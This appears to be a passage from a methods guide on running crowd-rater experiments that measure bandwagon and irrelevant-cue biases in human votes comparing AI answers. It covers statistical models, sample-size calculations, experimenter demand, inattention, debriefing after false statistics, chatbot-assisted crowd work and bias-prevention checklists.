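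| c | ½ if the cue is on A, −½ if it is on B, 0 if it is on neither or both |
| u | How much more or less than average this rater responds to the cue |
| ℓ | ½ if A is on the left, −½ if it is on the right |

The software estimates β, δ, κ and λ. β measures how closely the votes follow the pilot. If δ has the opposite sign to β, the extra sentence dilutes raters' judgment. κ is the average effect of moving the cue from B to A, and λ is the advantage of being on the left. Each kind of note should have its own κ and δ.

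The terms w and u make this a mixed-effects model. The software treats them as random draws from bell curves and estimates how widely they vary. If u varies a lot, a few raters are following most of the cues while others ignore them, a difference that Koo and colleagues' averages can't show. Researchers should also plot each rater's results, because a bell curve poorly describes a group in which some people always follow the cues and the rest never do.

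Suppose κ is 1.6. For two equally good answers, moving the cue from B to A raises A's share from 31% to 69%, a change of 38 percentage points. If 90% of raters prefer A without a cue, the same move raises A's share from 80% to 95%, only 15 points. A study with mostly lopsided pairs would therefore report a smaller effect than one with close pairs, even if raters responded to the cue in the same way. Researchers need to know the gap between the answers in each pair in advance.

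Researchers can resample whole raters as a check that doesn't depend on the model. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) did this 500 times in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, in which 500 crowd workers compared cases of AI bias. Each resample keeps all of a person's votes together, so twenty votes from one rater don't count as twenty independent opinions.

### How many raters to recruit

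A study could reasonably aim to detect a cue that changes an answer's vote share by 5 percentage points. A shift of this size can reverse the order of two closely matched models, although the likely effects in Koo and colleagues' study were much larger.

By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an answer gets a share p1 of the votes with the cue on its rival and p2 with the cue on itself, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of votes needed for each cue position is

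n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)))² / (p2 − p1)²

For a change from 50% to 55%, n is about 1,565.

That figure is correct only if all votes are independent, but votes from the same rater are correlated. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between a rater's votes is 0.05, the usual correction multiplies the required number of votes by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Researchers then need about 3,050 votes for each cue position, or 153 raters in each group.

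The experiment needs 1,530 raters, in ten groups of 153. Alexander and colleagues paid some of their workers $3.00 for 20 comparisons, and at that rate it would cost $4,590 before the recruitment website's fees. Long answers take more time to read, so raters of AI answers may need higher pay.

The correlation is a guess, and the number of raters needed depends heavily on it. At 0.2, each group would need 376 raters, so researchers should estimate the correlation from a small trial of the cues before they recruit everyone else. Giving each rater more pairs doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.05, doubling the pairs to 40 per rater would reduce each group by a quarter, to 116 raters.

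A study needs far fewer raters to detect larger effects. At a correlation of 0.05, 23 raters per group would be enough to detect a 13-point shift, which is one of the lower estimates for the irrelevant sentence in Koo and colleagues' study.

Comparing either cue position with the no-cue group takes more votes than comparing the two positions with each other. If a cue helps both answers equally, a 5-point difference between the two positions means each differs from the no-cue result by only 2.5 points. Detecting a 2.5-point difference takes about 6,270 votes per condition before any correction, four times as many as detecting a 5-point difference.

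Showing each pair twice to the same rater would save votes. Suppose raters change their choice in 30% of pairs, following the cue in 17.5% and opposing it in 12.5%. The net effect is again 5 points, and the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96√0.30 + 0.84√(0.30 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 940

That makes 1,880 votes in total, compared with 3,130 for two separate groups, in both cases before the correction for several votes per rater.

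Political scientists disagree about whether this saving is worth the risk. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss worries about repeated questions, and recommended using them whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion rests on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. The risk seems greater for a cue experiment than for most surveys, because a rater who sees the majority switch sides knows that at least one note is misleading. Researchers who repeat pairs should put the two versions far apart and publish the follow rate and the oppose rate for every rater.

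### Raters who guess the aim

A rater who sees a majority note may guess that the researchers are testing whether people follow majorities, and then follow the majority to be helpful. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect. It would make the experiment a poor guide to other settings, such as websites that show vote counts, where people aren't trying to please an experimenter.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimate how large such an effect could be by creating a stronger one on purpose. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, they told some people that they expected them to work, invest or give more than they normally would. They told others that they expected less. If the explicit statement is stronger than any hint already in the experiment, people's undisturbed behaviour should lie somewhere between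 the two results.

In a cue experiment, researchers could tell some raters, "We expect people who see these notes to choose the favoured answer more often than they normally would," and tell others "less often". Suppose moving the note changes the vote by 36 points in the first group and 24 in the second. A wish to please the researchers could explain part of the effect, but at least 24 points would remain.

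Across eleven standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, the gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. For a choice that splits people evenly, this would be about 6.5 percentage points. When de Quidt and colleagues instead told people "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less, the average gap rose to 0.6 standard deviations, or about 30 points. The majority note's estimated effect in Koo and colleagues' study was about that size or larger, while the lower estimates for the irrelevant sentence were well below 30 points. A strong wish to please could therefore explain the irrelevant sentence's whole effect, although a sentence about a taste for fruit isn't a request for a favour.

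The method also depends on people doing what the researcher seems to want, and most do. De Quidt and colleagues' *Online Appendix* reports on 266 people who divided money both with and without a request to give more. When asked, 180 gave more and only seven gave less. Raters who suspect a trick may be more likely to do the opposite, which is another reason to report how often raters go against the cue.

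Economists now seem only mildly concerned about this problem. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough, and that bounding the effects works well where doubts remain. Here, good design includes showing each rater only one version of each pair, because raters who see both can work out what the researchers changed.

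### Raters who don't pay attention

In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, political scientists Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that telling participants the purpose made little difference to their responses. A 2019 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, discusses a less reassuring explanation, that many participants hadn't taken in what the researchers told them.

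Inattention could also hide a cue effect, because raters who never read the note can't follow it. A small average effect may therefore mean that people resist majorities or that many didn't read the note. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can ask raters at the end what the note said and compare those who remember it with everyone else. The comparison is only suggestive, since people who read carefully may differ in other ways.

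Researchers should remove careless raters based only on what they did before seeing a cue. Otherwise the cue may affect who stays in the data. A rater who follows a misleading note and picks an obviously bad answer would look careless, and removing that rater would remove part of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure. Screening raters with five opening pairs that have an obvious winner and no cue would avoid this, since someone clicking at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

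### False statistics

Researchers who invent a majority are lying to participants, so the study needs approval from an ethics board and a debriefing. After the last vote, researchers should tell raters that the figures were false, explain why they used them, and let raters withdraw their data. If a note supported an answer with a factual error, the debriefing should also correct the error. Raters may warn others on workers' forums, so researchers should recruit all the groups at the same time and let each person take part only once.

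To test for bandwagon bias, researchers can sometimes show raters a true note about earlier votes instead of a false one. If raters split evenly on a pair, about 7% of random groups of 20 will contain exactly 13 people who preferred A. Researchers could find such a group among the votes cast without a cue and truthfully report that 13 of 20 earlier raters, or 65%, chose A. They could find another group with the same majority for B. An 85% majority is much harder to find, because only about 0.1% of random groups would contain exactly 17 people who preferred A. Even a true note would mislead raters, because the researchers picked the group for its result, so raters would need a debriefing whether the note was true or false.

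### Workers who ask a chatbot

A crowd worker can also copy both answers into a chatbot and ask it which is better. The experiment would then measure the chatbot's response to the cue instead of the worker's. How often this happens depends heavily on where researchers recruit.

The best evidence comes from Prolific, a recruitment website popular with academics. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with records of their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies since December 2022. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1.00% of their submissions, and the rate showed no clear rise over three years. This figure may be too high for Prolific as a whole because all of these workers used ChatGPT weekly, but it could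 also be too low because many used other chatbots whose histories weren't available.

Results from Amazon Mechanical Turk are much worse than those from Prolific. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same survey about drones on both websites in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted text into every written answer, or admitted using AI. This caught 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so they may not have been separate people acting independently.

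Suppose that moving a majority note changes people's choices by 37 percentage points. If chatbots cast 1% of the votes, the measured effect will be between about 36 and 38 points, however they respond to the note. If they cast 84% of the votes, the measured effect could be 6 points if they ignore the note or 90 if they always follow it. Xu and Malkin flagged people mainly for their written answers, so chatbots may have made less than 84% of the choices. Even so, a cue experiment on Mechanical Turk in 2026 would be hard to interpret.

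Chatbot use is harder to detect when crowd workers only click to choose an answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) asked 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers whether they had seen AI-written ones. Of the 44 who had, most recognized them by features of the text, such as an AI-like style, but a vote for answer A contains no text to examine. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't check.

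Researchers can still record whether a rater copies the answers or leaves the page, but neither is proof, because a careful rater may copy a name to look it up. In Xu and Malkin's data, frequent browser tab switching produced many false alarms and missed many people identified by the other signs.

Asking people not to use AI is easy. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to and flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 they hadn't asked. The difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), but there is little reason not to ask. Blocking copy and paste is less promising. On Mechanical Turk it seemed to reduce chatbot use, but 29% of participants then gave irrelevant or one-word answers to questions that needed more.

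Choosing the right workers probably matters most. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding them would have cut the rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. An individual researcher can't easily identify these workers, but a recruitment website can compare a worker's behaviour across many studies. Refusing payment has not been much of a deterrent so far. Among submissions with a recorded payment decision, 60 came from workers who had used ChatGPT despite clear instructions not to, and researchers paid for all 60.

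### Preventing the biases in ordinary studies

Most people who collect votes on AI answers want to avoid bias rather than study it. Much of the evidence on how to avoid it comes from studies of other tasks or of AI judges.

| Measure | Who or what the evidence comes from | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Hide earlier votes | Crowd workers | Judging whether documents are relevant |
| Hide system names | AI judges | Comparing AI answers |
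| Adjust for position and style | Arena's visitors | Comparing AI answers |
| Warn about the bias | AI judges | Comparing AI answers |
| Pay for accuracy | Students and crowd workers | Judging lines, trivia and data tables |
| Use a checklist | Past crowdsourcing studies | Various |
| Repeat anchor pairs | Crowd workers | Comparing cases of AI bias |

The simplest measure is to hide earlier votes until a rater has chosen. The case for it is strong, even though the evidence comes from documents, because raters can't follow votes they haven't seen and the study loses nothing by showing them later. The same reasoning applies to system names. Arena already hides these until after the vote, but its practice doesn't show how much hiding them affects people's choices.

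The two answers should appear at the same moment, in the same font and in boxes of the same size, to remove other differences that have nothing to do with the answers. If one model is slower, the site can wait until both have finished before showing either answer. Formatting is harder to handle because it can be part of an answer's value.

Draws and colleagues offer a twelve-item checklist for finding such problems before collecting any data. They adapted it from one that Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. Each item concerns a different bias, and the questions below apply the items to comparisons of AI answers.

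| Bias | What to ask about the task |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Do raters gain by choosing a particular answer or by hurrying? |
| Affect heuristic | Could raters favour a system because they like it? |
| Bandwagon effect | Can raters see votes, ranks or other people's opinions? |
| Salience | Does one answer stand out for a reason unrelated to quality? |
| Confirmation | Do raters already have strong views on the question? |
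| Availability | Does the question bring stereotypes to mind? |
| Anchoring | Could an earlier answer or score affect the next judgment? |
| Halo effect | Is there irrelevant information about either system? |
| Sunk cost | Do raters know at the start how long the task will take? |
| Overconfidence | Could raters think they know the subject better than they do? |
| Disaster neglect | Do raters know what could happen if they judge badly? |
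| Loss aversion | Could raters fear that they won't get paid? |

Koo and colleagues' study fails the question about the bandwagon effect because of its majority note, and the one about the halo effect because of its sentence about fruit. The researchers added both deliberately, but a requester could accidentally make the same mistakes by leaving a "most popular" label on the screen.

When a checklist item reveals a risk, Draws and colleagues suggest measuring the bias, changing the task or describing the problem alongside the published data. They applied the checklist to three years of papers from a crowdsourcing conference and found that most of the studies were open to at least one bias but few had tested for any. This shows that the checklist can find risks that researchers overlook, but not that using it leads to better votes.

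Warning raters about a bias is less reliable than removing the cue that triggers it. Sumita and colleagues found that naming the bias made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less likely to follow a majority note, but people may react differently. A warning about majorities also tells raters what the study is about, so some may avoid the popular answer even when it is better. Boonprakong and colleagues cite evidence that attempts to correct biases can backfire or wear off, and an earlier review that advises researchers to check that a bias occurs before trying to reduce it. Researchers should therefore test a warning on a separate experimental group before adding it to an ordinary rating task.

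The other crowdsourcing method that Sumita and colleagues tried was to ask for the answer that most people would give. It backfired with GPT-3.5 and would be a bad choice wherever raters can see a majority.

Paying raters a bonus for agreeing with the majority gives them a reason to guess what others think. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that methods for training chatbots commonly treat each vote as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. A vote meant to match the crowd is not such a draw. It would be safer to base the bonus only on pairs with a planted error, mixed in with the rest so that raters can't tell which ones count. But in earlier experiments, paying for accuracy sometimes reduced conformity, sometimes increased it and sometimes had no clear effect, so a study shouldn't rely on it alone.

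A study can include anchor pairs, which are repeated across many raters and always shown without a cue. They can reveal that something has gone wrong, but they don't prevent bias. If agreement on them falls halfway through a study, the newer raters may be careless or using a different standard. Showing the same rater an anchor pair twice, far apart in the study, also measures how often people change their minds for no reason.

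Alexander and colleagues prepared 30 anchor pairs and gave each comparison a 10% chance of being one of them. Two workers who saw the same anchor pair chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. We would expect this rate if a typical pair split the workers 62 to 38, since 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.529, and a lean of that size is easy to detect with enough votes. When they combined the workers' choices, 70 of the 306 cases ranked clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when they shuffled the choices at random.
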